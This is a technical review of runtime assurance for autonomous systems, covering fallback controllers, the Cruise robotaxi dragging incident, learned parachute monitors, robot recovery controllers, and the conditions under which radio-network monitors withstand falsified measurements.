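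Real detectors miss some faults, so the researchers calibrate theirs on recorded runs. In each run they find the first moment at which the network's error exceeded its normal range, and they set the alarm threshold from the detector's scores at those moments. The chance that a whole run stays within its limits is then at least

$$1 - \delta - \frac{1}{|A|+1} - \text{TV}$$

Here $\delta$ is the risk that the engineers choose, and $|A|$ is the number of recorded faults. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the faults in operation differ from the recorded ones. With 99 recorded faults, $\delta = 0.04$ and TV = 0, the guarantee is 95%.

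Suppose a car's neural network fails on one trip in a thousand, and engineers accept one undetected failure in 100,000 trips. The failure detector may then miss at most 1% of failures, which takes about 100 recorded failures to establish. To collect them, engineers would have to drive about 100,000 trips or provoke failures on purpose, and provoked failures might differ from natural ones.

All the tests were simulations, and none involved a car on a road. In one, a drone lost its vision while landing. It crashed with a standard planner, but with the fallback-safe planner it broke off the landing and flew away. In another, the drone had to cross a busy road with safe landing areas on both sides. It slowed before the road and crossed only once it had found a plan that reached the far side. With a controller that looked for a fallback only after the fault occurred, the drone came down on the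 road.

The largest test simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway. Its network was trained on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, and then tested in rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake to a stop. After calibration on 100 runs, with the risk set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway in the test runs. In more than 80% of the runs in which the fallback took over, the aircraft would have left the runway without it. This supports using the method where speeds are low and stopping is safe. A car stopped in a motorway lane is in much more danger than an aircraft stopped while taxiing, so the recovery set for a car is harder to find.

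### A margin that depends on the road surface

Every braking calculation so far assumes the car's grip is known. If ice limits braking to 2 m/s², a car at 30 m/s needs 225 metres to stop, instead of 56 on a dry road. A monitor that still uses the dry-road figure triggers 169 metres too late, even if it measures speed and distance perfectly.

Mao, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *SL1-Simplex*, adapt the Simplex architecture to this problem. Their fallback controls the speed of the car and of its wheels. It must also limit wheel slip, which they define as

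$$s = |v - r\omega|$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $r$ the radius of the wheel and $\omega$ the rate at which it turns. The slip is zero when the wheel rolls freely. If the car moves at 20 m/s while the wheel turns fast enough for only 17, the slip is 3 m/s and the tyre is partly sliding.

The fallback stores a model of the car for each kind of surface, such as dry, wet, snowy or icy, and switches between them as the surface changes. An adaptive controller compensates for differences between the model and the car. If the slip leaves its safe range or the estimated model error grows too large, the fallback takes over from the primary controller. On a surface that no stored model fits, it uses a model learned from the most recent sensor data. This learning runs all the time, because the car could lose control if data collection began only after it reached such a surface. A minimum interval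 between switches prevents rapid switching between controllers.

Mao, Gu and colleagues tested the design on AutoRally, a research vehicle. The design assumes that sensors detect the driving environment accurately, which is hard to do on a road with patches of invisible ice. It also takes its target speed from other software. If that software has missed an obstacle, the fallback will keep the car moving smoothly and prevent slip, but it will still drive towards the obstacle.

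### Making the controller prove that the road is clear

A monitor can build its own picture of the road instead of relying on the primary controller's. Jackson and colleagues argue that this does not solve the problem for cars. They want a monitor that engineers can verify, that does not intervene needlessly, and that prevents collisions in a wide range of conditions, but they think a conventional monitor cannot meet all three requirements.

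Snow, for example, makes it hard to build a monitor that is both reliable and easy to verify. A lidar, which measures distance with laser light, also picks up reflections from snowflakes. A simple monitor might brake if 10% of the readings are close to the car, but it could miss a motorcycle, which can cover less than 10% of the view. A more sensitive monitor would brake for snow on an empty road. Software that filters out the snow would solve both problems, but it makes the monitor harder to verify, and software that interprets camera images is even harder to verify.

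In their design, called certified control, the primary controller does the difficult work and the monitor only checks the result. Each proposed action comes with a certificate, a selection of sensor readings that supports the claim that the action is safe. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose among them but not invent any. To continue ahead, it must supply lidar points that satisfy three conditions:

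- Every point is at least the car's stopping distance away.
- The points reach from one side of the lane to the other and from bottom to top.
- The gaps between neighbouring points are smaller than a fixed limit.

Each point shows that the laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything. If the points are far enough away and close enough together, no obstacle wider and taller than the gaps between them can be within the stopping distance. The controller can leave out reflections from snowflakes, but it can't hide a large object, because leaving out that object's reflections makes a gap.

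The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti as snow. The monitor accepted certificates that left out the confetti. When they altered the controller to ignore plastic cables too, which stood for fallen branches, the monitor rejected the certificate. They proved the monitor correct by hand; it had 32 lines of code, compared with the controller's 2,162.

The proof covers only what the certificate states. A thin pole can fit between the points, and a paper bag leaves the same gap in them as a rock. The controller may also fail to produce a valid certificate when the road is clear, which makes the car brake unnecessarily. More importantly for the Tempe crash, the certificate covers the car's own lane at one moment and doesn't predict who will enter it. It would have stayed valid while the woman crossed the neighbouring lane. She entered the SUV's lane about 1.5 seconds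 before impact, when the SUV was 28 metres away and needed about 27 metres to stop, braking at 7 m/s². The check would have failed at that point, just early enough for the SUV to stop if it had braked fully at once.

### A wrong turn with no immediate danger

Suppose an electric delivery van has 30 kilometres of range left and its depot is 20 kilometres away. The van joins a motorway in the wrong direction, and the next exit is 12 kilometres ahead. When it reaches the exit, it has 18 kilometres of range and 32 to drive. It has kept to its lane and its distance from other traffic, but the mission failed when it joined the motorway. If running out of charge counts as total failure, that single decision caused it, and the monitor could do nothing useful for several minutes afterwards.

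Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested monitors on failures of this kind. In their simulation, a vehicle had to pass certain checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and finish within a fuel budget. They introduced faults into its high-level commands that made it, for example, skip a checkpoint or take a route that used too much fuel.

Without a monitor, the vehicle completed 44% of its missions. A monitor that checked whether the current state broke a mission rule detected 41% of the faults, but the completion rate stayed at 44%. This monitor called the fallback about 30 times per run, usually after the mission was already compromised. A monitor that predicted the result of each command before the vehicle carried it out raised the completion rate to 73%, with about five fallback calls per run. Monitors that checked only driving safety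 detected none of these faults, whether or not they predicted the results of commands.

Prediction helped only if it reached far enough ahead. The completion rate was 52% with one step of prediction and 72% with four, and longer predictions added almost nothing. In the van example, a check that looked only one kilometre ahead would show a van driving safely along a motorway with plenty of charge.

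In all 30 missions that still failed with the predictive monitor, the fallback had taken over at some point but could not rescue the mission. It could slow the vehicle and keep it in its lane, but it could not provide the new route that a vehicle on the wrong road needs. The study used 108 runs per monitor in a simple simulator, with faults that Tsai and Hariri designed, so the percentages are weak evidence about real traffic. The comparison between the two mission monitors is more informative, because both used the mission's rules but only one checked commands in advance.

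### Which driving functions qualify

A reactive monitor is well suited to braking for a visible obstacle, provided the car is moving slowly enough to stop within its sensors' range on the available grip. It is also well suited to limiting wheel slip, because slip can be measured, and easing the brakes or the throttle reverses it. Neither task requires the monitor to understand the whole traffic scene.

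Lane keeping meets the preconditions for runtime assurance only with a fast automatic fallback. A computer that measures sideways movement can act well within 0.47 seconds, but a person who has stopped watching the road cannot. The operator in Tempe looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. In the steering example, the car would drift nearly 4 metres during that delay of about one second.

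A reactive monitor is not enough when it shares the primary controller's perception and that perception is wrong about something the danger depends on. The designer then needs separate sensors, a certificate, or a controller that keeps a fallback plan ready in case its perception fails. Predicting what other people will do remains the weakest part of all three, and driving more slowly is often the only dependable way to compensate.

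A manoeuvre that the car cannot safely abandon partway needs a check before it begins. If a car pulls out of a side road 40 metres in front of another travelling at 30 m/s, the second car cannot avoid a collision by braking, because it needs 56 metres to stop. The first car creates this danger with one decision at walking pace, and its usual fallback of stopping would leave it in the other car's path.

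## A robotaxi whose fallback manoeuvre dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. Nobody was inside the taxi. It braked to a stop, but instead of staying there, it moved towards the kerb to get out of the traffic. The pedestrian was trapped underneath, and the taxi dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

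Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent's published report is partly redacted, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

### From the first impact to the final stop

The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light changed, the pedestrian started to cross on the far side of the junction, against her signal. The robotaxi accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in its lane, because its software predicted she would be out of the way in time. She left the lane in time, but oncoming traffic blocked her path and she stopped in front of the Nissan. Its driver hit her without braking and later fled.

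| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph. The robotaxi is travelling at 17.6 mph. |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software loses track of her, and afterwards detects her only intermittently. |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead. The robotaxi is travelling at 18.4 mph. |
| −0.25 | The software sends steering and braking commands at 19.1 mph. |
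| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph. |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back. |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which slows the car gradually. |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good, with a tyre on at least one of her legs. |

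The robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian if it had started to brake when she entered its lane, but it started half a second later. The emergency stop brought the car to a standstill less than two seconds after the impact, but the car moved again after a twentieth of a second.

The pull-over could have continued for up to 100 feet, but a monitor that measured only wheel slip cut it short. The software never recognised that a person was under the car.

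California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with another state regulator, the suspension order described a manoeuvre that "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". Koopman has no doubt that the manoeuvre made the pedestrian's injuries much worse. Neither cites medical evidence that distinguishes the injuries caused by the dragging from those she already had.

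### How the software chose to pull over

After a collision, the robotaxi would in many cases pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that a collision detection subsystem chose between these fallbacks based on who else was involved, which part of the car had made contact and how severe the impact seemed.

The subsystem classified this impact as a side collision because it relied on tracking data from just before the impact, when the pedestrian was so close that the car's body hid much of her from the lidar. After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software also failed to register that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, so the car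 began a largely unnecessary manoeuvre.

The car had other evidence of what had happened. A camera on its left side had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car had also initially braked because something was in the road ahead, which the software treated as a possible pedestrian or cyclist. It then hit the object and drove on without establishing where it had gone.

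Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. If that is right, the components worked as intended, and the fault lay in a design that let the car start moving based on a doubtful classification.

### When a fallback is safe to start

Earlier sections defined the recoverable states for a single fallback whose starting state is known. Here the software had to choose between fallbacks without knowing the state. Let $R_b$ be the set of states from which fallback $b$ avoids total failure, and let $X$ be the set of all states that fit the system's measurements. Fallback $b$ is safe to start only if

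$$X \subseteq R_b$$

When the robotaxi first stopped, $X$ included states with a person under the car and states with nobody there. Pulling over was safe only if nobody was there, while staying put on a city street with a 25 mph limit was tolerable in either case. The software acted on its best estimate, which was wrong, instead of accounting for every state in $X$.

Sometimes no fallback passes this strict test, and the designer has to weigh the risks. Suppose dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes. Pulling over is then worthwhile only if the chance that somebody is under the car is below 1 in 10,000. If the car has hit an object that might have been a person and lost track of it, no software could justify an estimate that low.

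The single-decision condition applies only to the primary controller, because the fallback is trusted by design. In San Francisco, the car was standing still when its fallback made the decision that did irreversible harm. The usual conditions on the primary controller do not protect against that. If the fallback can do serious damage, its first action also needs to be checked before it is carried out.

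Koopman proposes that before the vehicle moves at all, it should establish the position of every vulnerable road user nearby, including anyone who might be underneath. If it can't, it should wait for a person to look. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. They recalled seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. Staff would have needed more than a few seconds to watch the delayed video and respond, but the car could have stayed stopped on that street while they did.

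### The minimal risk condition

The pull-over was meant to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", a term from SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation. It means a stable, stopped condition that a vehicle reaches to reduce the risk of a crash when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. Vehicles at levels 4 and 5 must be able to reach one without relying on a human driver to take over.

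Koopman points out that, despite the name, the risk in a "minimal risk condition" need not be minimal in any objective sense, and that J3016, the recommended practice that defines the term, excludes safety from its scope. The robotaxi was already stationary in the kerb lane when it set off to reach its minimal risk condition.

A rule to always stop in place would have helped in San Francisco but would be dangerous elsewhere. Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, give the left-hand lane of a motorway and the inside of a tunnel as places where stopping could be very risky. Even in ordinary traffic, unexpected braking could cause a close-following vehicle to hit the robotaxi from behind, as Cruise warned in a later recall (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*).

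Pulling over has a different weakness because the vehicle has to keep driving. It must locate the kerb, detect any cyclist coming up alongside and check that its wheels and steering still work. After a collision or a sensor fault, the equipment it needs for this may be what has failed.

Törngren and colleagues therefore extend the Simplex architecture with a fallback that can perform several manoeuvres, including making an emergency stop and pulling over. Designers should avoid faults that could disable both the fallback and the main driving software. This design would not have helped the pedestrian if the fallback had also classified the impact as a side collision.

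Researchers have put much less work into recovery than into detection. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys monitors for the neural networks that interpret camera images and other sensor data. Most of the studies it covers end when the monitor raises an alarm. The most common recovery is to switch to a simpler controller that does not need the faulty network, but such a controller is hard to build for a vehicle that depends on vision. Designers therefore tend to make the vehicle hand control to a human driver or brake hard, and neither is always safe.

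Some of the alternatives in the survey repair the perception instead of replacing the controller. Software can remove fog or water drops from an image, but it cannot reveal a person who was never in the sensor's view. The system can also turn to a backup sensor, which makes $X$ smaller, so more fallbacks pass the test.

### The recall

Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October 2023 and filed a recall on 7 November. The recall covered all 950 units of the driverless software that contained the collision detection subsystem, in versions dating back to October 2021. Cruise said the defect could make a car pull over when it should stay put, after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. The remedy was a software update, which Cruise said would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

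Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations to estimate how often this could happen. It arrived at one similar collision with a risk of serious injury for every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. At that rate, a fleet that drives 5 million miles a year would have one such collision every 2 to 20 years. Road testing is therefore a poor way to find these cases, and engineers have to ask in advance which states would make each fallback harmful.

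The update corrects the car's response to one kind of collision. Cruise's recall report does not mention a general rule that the car must wait for confirmation whenever it has lost track of someone it may have hit.

### A parachute that ends the flight

Some fallbacks are so simple that they leave little room for choosing the wrong manoeuvre. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a six-rotor drone whose fallback was to switch off its rotors and open a parachute. An ordinary autopilot flew the drone along a planned path inside a box of permitted airspace. The simulation included random winds strong enough that, without a monitor, the drone left the box on about a quarter of its flights.

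The parachute can open only once, and the flight is then over. Out of 100 flights, about 25 need it. A monitor that also opens it on one in five of the others ends 15 missions for nothing. The researchers therefore trained the monitor by reinforcement learning, with a penalty of 1 for leaving the box and a smaller penalty $\alpha$ for opening the parachute. Let $p$ be the chance that the drone leaves the box if the autopilot keeps control, and $q$ the chance that it leaves anyway after the parachute opens. If the monitor has to decide now and later penalties count in full, opening the parachute pays only when

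$$p > q + \alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.05$, the monitor should open it. If $q$ is 0.45 instead, the danger is just as great, but the monitor should not open it because the fallback no longer helps enough.

The value of $q$ depends on where the drone is. The simulated parachute slowed only the vertical motion, so the drone could keep moving sideways as it came down. Suppose the drone is 30 metres up, moving sideways at 2 m/s and descending at 5 m/s. It takes 6 seconds to land and travels 12 metres sideways. If the monitor opens the parachute 10 metres from the side of the box, the drone still leaves the box. From a height of 10 metres, the drone would travel only 4 metres sideways, so opening the parachute at the same distance from the side would keep it inside.

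The baseline monitor triggered at a fixed distance from the edge, whatever the drone's speed. The learned monitor also took speed and wind into account. It combined its inputs in a weighted sum, not a neural network, so that engineers could inspect and verify it. Training was difficult because opening the parachute could not be undone. If the learner's random trials open the parachute with a probability of 1% at each step, fewer than 1 in 100 flights of 500 steps finish. Lazarus and colleagues solved this by starting training from flights that the baseline monitor had supervised.

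The learned monitor consistently gave a better trade-off between staying in the box and opening the parachute. The simulation covered one simple mission. Its only measure of safety was whether the drone left the box, so a drone that came down on a busy road inside the box would have counted as safe.

### Recovery controllers that caused more falls

A fallback that hands control back can do harm repeatedly. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) simulated robots that learn to walk or run by trial and error. When a robot tilts or sinks too far from an upright posture, a recovery controller takes over and returns control once the robot is back in the safe region.

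To test how good this fallback has to be, the researchers gave a two-legged walker recovery controllers of different quality. They measured each controller's catch rate, the share of imminent falls it prevents, on 200 states recorded as an unassisted walker crossed the trigger boundary. In 88% to 97% of these states, the walker without help fell within about 20 simulation steps. Each training run then lasted 8 million steps.

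| Catch rate of the recovery controller | Falls during training | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 9,634 | 636 |
| No recovery controller | 37,954 | 848 |
| 72% | 120,080 | 29 |
| 58% | 115,608 | 30 |

In a single emergency, a controller that prevents 72% of falls is far better than none. But over all of training, it led to about three times as many falls as having no controller, because the walker learned almost nothing about walking and kept needing rescue.

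The walker fell once every 211 steps without a fallback and once every 67 steps with the 72% controller. If that controller's catch rate was the same in training as in the test, the walker fell once every 3.6 handovers, so a handover came about every 19 steps. The same calculation gives 25 steps for the 97% controller. If a handover comes every 20 steps, the fallback must catch more than about 90% of falls to do better than no fallback. This is a rough estimate, because the researchers tested nothing between 72% and 97%, and the calculation wrongly predicts that the 58% controller would do clearly worse than the 72% one.

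The trigger's position also mattered. With an earlier trigger that often missed the walker's collapses, even the 97% controller left 33,000 to 35,500 falls. The 58% controller did less damage with that trigger, at 41,000 to 55,000 falls, because it rarely took over.

A weak fallback can still be better than none. On a four-legged robot, the recovery controller succeeded in only 70% to 91% of its attempts. The robot fell about 52,000 and 55,000 times under two existing training methods that used the controller, compared with 37,600 times under a standard method without it. Under SafeExplorer, the researchers' own method, it fell 866 times. SafeExplorer has the robot imitate the recovery controller's actions only when the recovery succeeded, and doesn't treat those actions as the robot's own. However, the recovery controller also fell while it was learning, and counting those falls lowers the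 reduction on this robot from a factor of 43 to a factor of 2.

Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring a recovery controller's catch rate before using it, starting from the states in which handovers will happen. For a robotaxi, averaging over those states could hide the worst case. If one collision in a thousand leaves a person under the car, a pull-over that drags that person every time could still have a 99.9% catch rate. Testers would have to include such states deliberately and judge the manoeuvre on them separately.

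## A radio network whose monitor is fed false measurements

A mobile phone network divides an area into cells, each served by a base station. When one cell has too much traffic, a controller can move some of it to neighbouring cells. Under the O-RAN specifications for such networks, operators can install control programs from other companies. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (2025) describes the "near-real-time" controller that hosts these programs and acts at intervals of 10 milliseconds to 1 second. Some of the programs use learned policies to balance load or save energy.

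*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, an October 2026 preprint by Yasser Al-Eryani, examines whether runtime assurance can protect a radio network when an attacker falsifies some of the monitor's measurements. Nobody appears to have published a reply or an independent test yet.

### The network and its measurements

Al-Eryani models the network in discrete steps:

$$x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + w_k, \qquad y_k = Cx_k + v_k + a_k$$

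The list $x_k$ contains each cell's deviation from its target load at step $k$, scaled so that a deviation of 1 is an overload. The controller's decision is $u_k$, and $w_k$ is a random disturbance. The matrix $A$ describes how load fades and spreads to neighbouring cells, and $B$ describes the effect of each decision. The monitor receives the readings $y_k$. The matrix $C$ (not the constraint set of the first section) describes which loads each measurement channel reflects, $v_k$ is ordinary noise, and $a_k$ is whatever the attacker adds.

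In the main tests, an uncorrected deviation can grow by 48% per step. At that rate, a deviation of 0.1 takes six steps to become an overload, so a monitor with correct readings gets several warnings. The fallback is a verified controller with stronger powers than the learned one. The network's gradual degradation helps only if the monitor can measure it. The monitor can't rely on the base station's reply to a command, because, as *SoK* (2026) points out, an acknowledgement and a later change in the measurements are different milestones.

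Some channels carry load estimates based on phones' reports, so an attacker with phones in the cell can influence them. Others carry figures that the base station computes itself, such as the share of its radio capacity in use. Al-Eryani assumes that the attacker can write any values to $q$ channels and can also influence the learned controller.

An attacker could instead create real traffic and report it truthfully. In a separate simulation, the network stayed safe with up to 2 extra sessions per period but not with 5. The monitor triggered correctly, but the fallback could not handle the load, so more accurate measurements would not have helped.

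### Outvoting the false readings

Suppose a cell can handle 100 connections and the monitor should trigger above 80. Three sensors report loads of 60, 60 and 95. If at most one reading is false, the load must be 60, because any other value would make at least two readings false. If two may be false, the load could be 95, and the monitor cannot determine whether to trigger.

If every sensor measures the same load, the monitor needs more than $2q$ sensors to withstand $q$ false ones. For example, when up to two sensors may be false, five readings of 60, 60, 60, 95 and 95 show that the load is 60, but with only four readings of 60, 60, 95 and 95, the load could be either value.

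In a network, different channels reflect different cells, and load spreads between cells over time. So the general condition concerns what the monitor can work out from a series of readings. A system is observable if no two different states produce the same series. It is $k$-sparse observable if it stays observable after the removal of any $k$ channels. The margin for this is

$$\gamma_k = \min_{|\Gamma|=k} \sigma_{\min}\big(O(A, C_{\Gamma^c})\big)$$

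Here $\Gamma$ is a set of $k$ channels, and $C_{\Gamma^c}$ is the matrix $C$ with the rows for those channels removed. $O$ stacks the readings from successive steps into one matrix, and its smallest singular value, $\sigma_{\min}$, measures how strongly the least visible change in the network's state affects the readings. The system is $k$-sparse observable exactly when $\gamma_k > 0$.

Let $Q$ again be the set of states in which the monitor should leave the primary controller in charge. Al-Eryani proves that a monitor which hands over only once the state has left $Q$ can guarantee safety against every attack on up to $q$ channels if and only if the system is $2q$-sparse observable. The theorem assumes noiseless readings, an immediate handover and an attacker who always uses the same channels. It also assumes the single-decision condition, which is that the first step out of $Q$ ends in a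 recoverable state.

The condition is sufficient because it leaves only one state that can explain the readings with at most $q$ false channels, and the monitor can compute that state. If two different states could each explain the readings this way, they would agree on all but at most $2q$ channels. Without those channels, the monitor could not tell the two states apart, so the system would not be $2q$-sparse observable. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) gives the same doubled requirement for recovering a system's true state.

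If the condition fails, some change in load shows up on no more than $2q$ channels. The attacker hides it on half of them. The other half show it correctly, but the monitor can't tell which half is false. As with the four sensors above, two explanations fit the readings exactly, one with an overload and one without. More computing power doesn't help the monitor choose between them.

This half of the proof also assumes that the learned controller can drive the network into the hidden state. In a test with six cells, the controller could not do this when it could act on only one or two of them. Such a network may be safe even though the monitor cannot observe everything.

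### Measuring only what the limit depends on

The monitor doesn't always need to know every cell's load. Suppose two neighbouring cells have one sensor each, and three independent counters measure their combined load. Both cell sensors read 60, and all three counters read 100. If only one reading is false, the total is 100, but the first cell's load could be 40 and the second's 60, or the reverse. The monitor can enforce a limit on the total but not a limit of 50 on the first cell.

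Al-Eryani writes the limit as $\|Hx\|_\infty \le x_{\max}$, where the matrix $H$ selects or combines the loads that matter. This weakens the condition, which now requires only that any change hidden by removing $2q$ channels leave $Hx$ unchanged. In a ring of six cells, the monitor could tolerate one false channel when the limit applied to every cell, two when it applied to one cell, and three when it applied to the total load. Limiting three of the cells gave no improvement over limiting all six.

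Across 32 simulated networks, stating the limit for the total load let the monitor withstand more false channels in 78% of cases. It never helped when the cells formed a one-way chain. It also weakens the protection, because a limit on the total lets one cell be overloaded while another is nearly empty.

### One attack on five monitors

Al-Eryani simulated an attack on the ring of six cells. The monitor had six channels derived from phones and two counters inside base stations. It could withstand one false channel, but the attacker controlled two.

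| How the monitor decides | Fallback takes over | Largest deviation | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts one explanation, which the attacker selects | Never | 52.9 | From step 16 |
| Fits one estimate to all readings by least squares | Step 14 | 0.770 | No |
| Hands over if the explanations disagree | Step 5 | 0.228 | No |
| Hands over if any explanation crosses the trigger | Step 13 | 0.580 | No |
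| Does the same, but with an out-of-date estimate | Step 18 | 18.5 | From step 16 |

The network took 16 steps to become overloaded, but the first monitor's estimate fell throughout. By then, the estimate was 65 times too low, so only an extremely low threshold could have caught the overload.

The least-squares monitor, which Al-Eryani describes as current practice, triggered in time, so the attack did not defeat an ordinary monitor in this test. But the readings would have been the same under the harmless explanation, and the monitor would then have taken control at step 14 from a controller that was doing nothing wrong.

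The last monitor failed because working out the state takes several readings. If it takes six readings, the estimate is five steps old, and a deviation can grow sevenfold in that time. The designer must add this lag to the detection delay or, as in the fourth monitor, project the estimate forward to the present.

The attacker also needs an accurate model of the network. When the attacker's model had a 1% error, the tampering left detectable traces in 92% of trials. With a 0.5% error, it left them in 76%. This gives some protection, but an operator cannot count on the attacker's model being inaccurate. Al-Eryani claims to have established only the mechanisms, not the exact numbers, because the study's model simplifies real traffic and most of the tests used one small ring.

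### Random errors and deliberate ones

Engineers often treat a monitor's errors as random. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* says the strongest guarantee based on this assumption comes from a 2026 paper by Sylvester Kaczmarek. His model describes the monitor by its false-alarm rate, its miss rate and the distribution of its detection delays, all of which engineers can measure. He uses these to derive an upper bound on the probability of failure over a fixed period.

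A much simpler bound, which is not Kaczmarek's formula, shows how such figures combine. Suppose a system meets at most $N$ dangerous situations in the period. The monitor misses each with probability $\beta$, and when it does detect one, the fallback takes over too late with probability $p$. If the fallback otherwise works, then

$$P(\text{failure}) \le N\,[\beta + (1-\beta)\,p]$$

With 20 situations a year, a miss rate of 0.1% and a 0.2% chance of a late takeover, the risk is at most about 6% a year. Halving the miss rate lowers this bound to about 5%. False alarms do not affect the bound, but they determine how often the fallback interrupts the controller unnecessarily.

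The miss rate applies to the situations in which engineers measured it, but an attacker can deliberately and repeatedly create the situations that the monitor misses. Suppose three independent sensors each fail to show an overload 1% of the time. The majority is then wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Now suppose the sensors are perfect except that an attacker controls some of them. An attacker who controls one sensor can never change the majority, but an attacker who controls two can change it at any time. Control of the second sensor raises the probability of a miss from zero to whatever the attacker wants, so the guarantee fails abruptly.

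A safety margin can absorb short random errors. *Technical-Report* (2023) gives the example of a vehicle with graded levels of safety. At the safest level, its monitor can misjudge the risk for two cycles before the vehicle breaks its safe-distance rule. The next level allows one such cycle, and the level after that allows none. Independent errors seldom last for many cycles, but an attacker can keep a reading false for as long as necessary.

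Even without an attacker, a measured rate may not hold in new conditions. In *RESCUE*'s robot tests, engineers set one monitor to raise false alarms in 5% of cases, but it raised them in 26.5%.

The calculation for three sensors also assumes that they fail independently. If all three depend on the same phone's reports, one false report corrupts them all, and a majority vote is no better than a single sensor. Programs that check one another have the same weakness when they share their inputs. Al-Eryani simulated five software agents that scored each other on whether their reports agreed. When one agent made a false report, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. But when the attacker falsified the readings, every agent's conclusion was correct for the readings it received. No score fell below 0.48, although the largest deviation reached 35 times the limit.

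Protecting the monitor's software is therefore not enough. Kaczmarek's *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications* describes a safety supervisor for a lunar rover. He assumes that an attacker can interfere with the rover's perception but not with the supervisor. Since the supervisor uses quantities such as the predicted time to a collision, that assumption must cover its measurements as well as its code.

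### Adding measurements that the attacker cannot change

Encryption and identity checks prevent outsiders from impersonating a phone, but they do not ensure that the phone's own reports are true. *Closing the Visibility Gap* (2025) criticises current O-RAN security practice for assuming that a component that has proved its identity will keep behaving properly.

Software can also search for suspicious data. Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN*, built separate defences against attacks on messages, data and control logic. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, a detector found between 62% and 99% of falsified measurements, depending on how much the attacker had exaggerated them. Such a detector relies on false data looking unusual, so it cannot help when a safe network and an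 unsafe one would produce identical readings.

A measurement that the attacker cannot tamper with removes the ambiguity. In the four-sensor example, one accurate counter inside the base station would establish the load, whatever the other sensors read. In the ring of six cells, two such counters let the monitor withstand one false channel. Three let it withstand false readings on all six phone channels, because the counters alone were enough to calculate every cell's load. If the monitor is not set up to trust the counters over the other channels, the same three protect against only two false channels.

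The position of the counters matters too. Two counters protected against two false channels when they were in adjacent cells, but against only one when they were on opposite sides of the ring. Al-Eryani warns that another layout could reverse this, so an operator has to calculate the best positions for each network. If an attacker takes over a base station, that station's counters can no longer be trusted.

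When Al-Eryani estimated the network's model from recorded data, a 0.14% error was enough for the calculation to give three false channels instead of the correct number, one. The error made hidden changes appear barely visible, so a test that only checks whether $\gamma_{2q}$ is above zero accepts them. An operator should instead require $\gamma_{2q}$ to exceed a minimum that depends on the noise.

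Speed is another obstacle. A faster method can check a network of 500 cells in about three minutes, which is fast enough before installation. But during operation, the study's monitor works out the state by trying every combination of suspect channels, and if 25 of 100 channels may be false, there are more than $10^{23}$ combinations. Faster methods exist, but Al-Eryani did not test them, so the study does not show that a large network could run this monitor in time.

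### Handing over when in doubt

If the readings fit several states, the monitor can hand control to the fallback whenever any of those states lies beyond the trigger. With the readings 60, 60, 95 and 95, it would act on 95. This keeps the network safe even when the observability condition fails, as long as the true state is among the candidates and the fallback still has time to act.

The cost is that the fallback takes over more often. Let $\bar v$ be the largest total noise in the readings that the monitor uses at one time, $\tau$ the deviation at which it triggers, and $\tau_0$ the deviation up to which the learned controller should be free to run. If the limit applies to every cell, the monitor avoids needless handovers only if

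$$\gamma_{2q} \ge \frac{2\bar v}{\tau - \tau_0}$$

In one configuration, the margin was 0.913, the trigger 0.30 and the free range 0.20. With these values, the noise could be at most about 0.046. With more noise, the monitor might take control from a learned controller that was still within its free range. If $\gamma_{2q}$ is zero, an attacker can keep the fallback in control permanently.

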